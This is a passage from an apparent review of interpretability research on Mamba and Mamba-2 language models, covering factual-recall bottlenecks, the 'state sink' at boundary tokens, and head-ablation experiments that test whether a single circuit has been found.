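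Some of their figures conflict. For Mamba, they report an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which is impossible. The largest improvement reportedly came on an instruction-following test, yet in their comparison of layers, the score on this test is 72.5% with or without steering layer 20. Steering the neighbouring layers lowered the score, so this comparison suggests only that layer 20 tolerates the change better. They also retrained a modified Mamba that did better on several tests, but they made seven changes at once, so the improvement doesn't confirm the bottleneck.

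Their comparison with the transformer GPT-2 small is more informative. Disturbing selected subspaces made Mamba worse at all nine types of fact they tested, but made GPT-2 better at seven of them. In the last layer, the knowledge-related subspaces for facts of the same type overlapped by 72% in Mamba and 38% in GPT-2. Both results fit the idea that Mamba stores facts in fewer, more widely shared directions. But GPT-2 has no step size, so the disturbances in the two models may not be equivalent.

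### The state sink

Transformers often direct a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied a counterpart in Mamba called the state sink, where the step size is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. A boundary token can therefore clear the state and give it a fresh starting point. Step sizes don't have to add up to 1, unlike attention weights, whose surplus has to go to some token.

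The original Mamba computes a separate step size for each channel, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and computes one for each head. To find the heads responsible for the sink, Jiang and Zhang compared each head's step-size signal at four types of token with its average elsewhere. They called a head a specialist if the signal rose above a threshold for the opening marker and for no other type. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 of the 5,120 heads were specialists.

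Silencing these heads raised the penalty on the first eight tokens of a text by 1.70 more than silencing random sets of 254 heads. An increase of 1.70 makes the typical probability of the right token 5.5 times lower. On this evidence alone, many researchers would have called these heads the circuit for handling boundaries.

### Two sets of heads

Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of 254 heads, this time by highest activation. Only 13 heads were in both sets. Silencing the second set did at least as much damage as silencing the first.

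The effect might have come entirely from the 13 shared heads, so they silenced the heads unique to each set. They did the same in a smaller model, where the sets have 251 heads each and share 11. The table shows how much more the penalty rose than when they silenced random sets of the same size. A negative number means that silencing the random heads raised the penalty more.

| Model and predicted tokens | Specialists | High-activation heads | Specialists without shared heads | High-activation heads without shared heads |
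|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, first eight tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, first eight tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, at least one group without shared heads still has a clear effect, so the shared heads are not the whole circuit either. But only in the last row do both groups have a clear effect. In the smaller model, the specialists matter less than random heads once the shared heads are removed. So the evidence that neither rule finds everything is stronger than the evidence for two separate circuits.

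The two sets also look more like overlapping parts of a larger mechanism, each selected by a different rule, than complete substitutes for each other. If either could fully replace the other, silencing just one would do little harm.

### What the step size fails to explain

Two further tests concern the signal that Jiang and Zhang used to find the specialists. Another 1,810 heads in the larger model respond to exactly two types of boundary token, and their responses to the opening marker and the newline are very similar (cosine similarity of about 0.9). Yet on newlines in Wikipedia text, silencing the specialists raised the penalty by 7.42 more than silencing random heads did, while silencing these heads raised it by 5.79 less than silencing random heads. The similarity was also a poor guide because comparable sets of random heads had cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.86.

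The other test changed the specialists' step size directly, removing its response to boundaries. If they matter because of this response, removing it should do about as much damage as silencing them. Removing it changed the penalty by at most 0.16, whereas silencing the same heads raised the penalty by 1.5 to 7.3. The response helped identify heads that matter, but most of their effect does not depend on it.

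In the original Mamba, removing the step size accounted for most of the effect on the first eight tokens. The comparison with Mamba-2 isn't exact, because the intervention in the original Mamba set the whole step size to zero, while the one in Mamba-2 left a learned constant in place.

The specialists also matter well beyond the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and counted a trial as successful if the model gave the answer a high enough probability. The larger Mamba-2 succeeded in all 30 trials, but in none when the specialists were silenced. Silencing a comparison set of other heads with equally strong step-size signals did no harm. In the original Mamba, silencing such a set also reduced success to zero, so its specialists are not uniquely important for this task either.

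Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a step size forces each Mamba-2 head to respond to several types of boundary, so overlapping sets of heads handle the different types. Grouping the original Mamba's channels at random did not reproduce this pattern, so coarser units alone don't explain it. The models also differ in other ways, including state size.

### When has someone found the circuit?

Ablating a set of components can show that a model depends on that set, but not that other sets matter less. Lakretz and colleagues could compare all the individual units in their LSTM, but there are more than $10^{400}$ ways to choose 254 heads from 5,120, which is too many to compare.

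As a quick check, Jiang and Zhang recommend finding a second set of components with a different kind of probe, then ablating the components unique to each set. If the components found only in the second set also matter, the first set is at best part of the circuit. Passing the check would not prove that a circuit is unique, because a third method might still find something else.

They also suggest re-examining the 2024 results on factual recall because heads share a step size. That reason doesn't apply to Sharma and colleagues' work, which used an original 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba rather than a Mamba-2, but the broader concern does, since edits at many layers succeeded. The claim about layer 39 has better support, because several kinds of intervention identified it and swapping names there changed the answer in the intended direction. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso still call it a bottleneck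 within a larger circuit, since layer 15 was also in every one of their minimal sets and its role is unknown.
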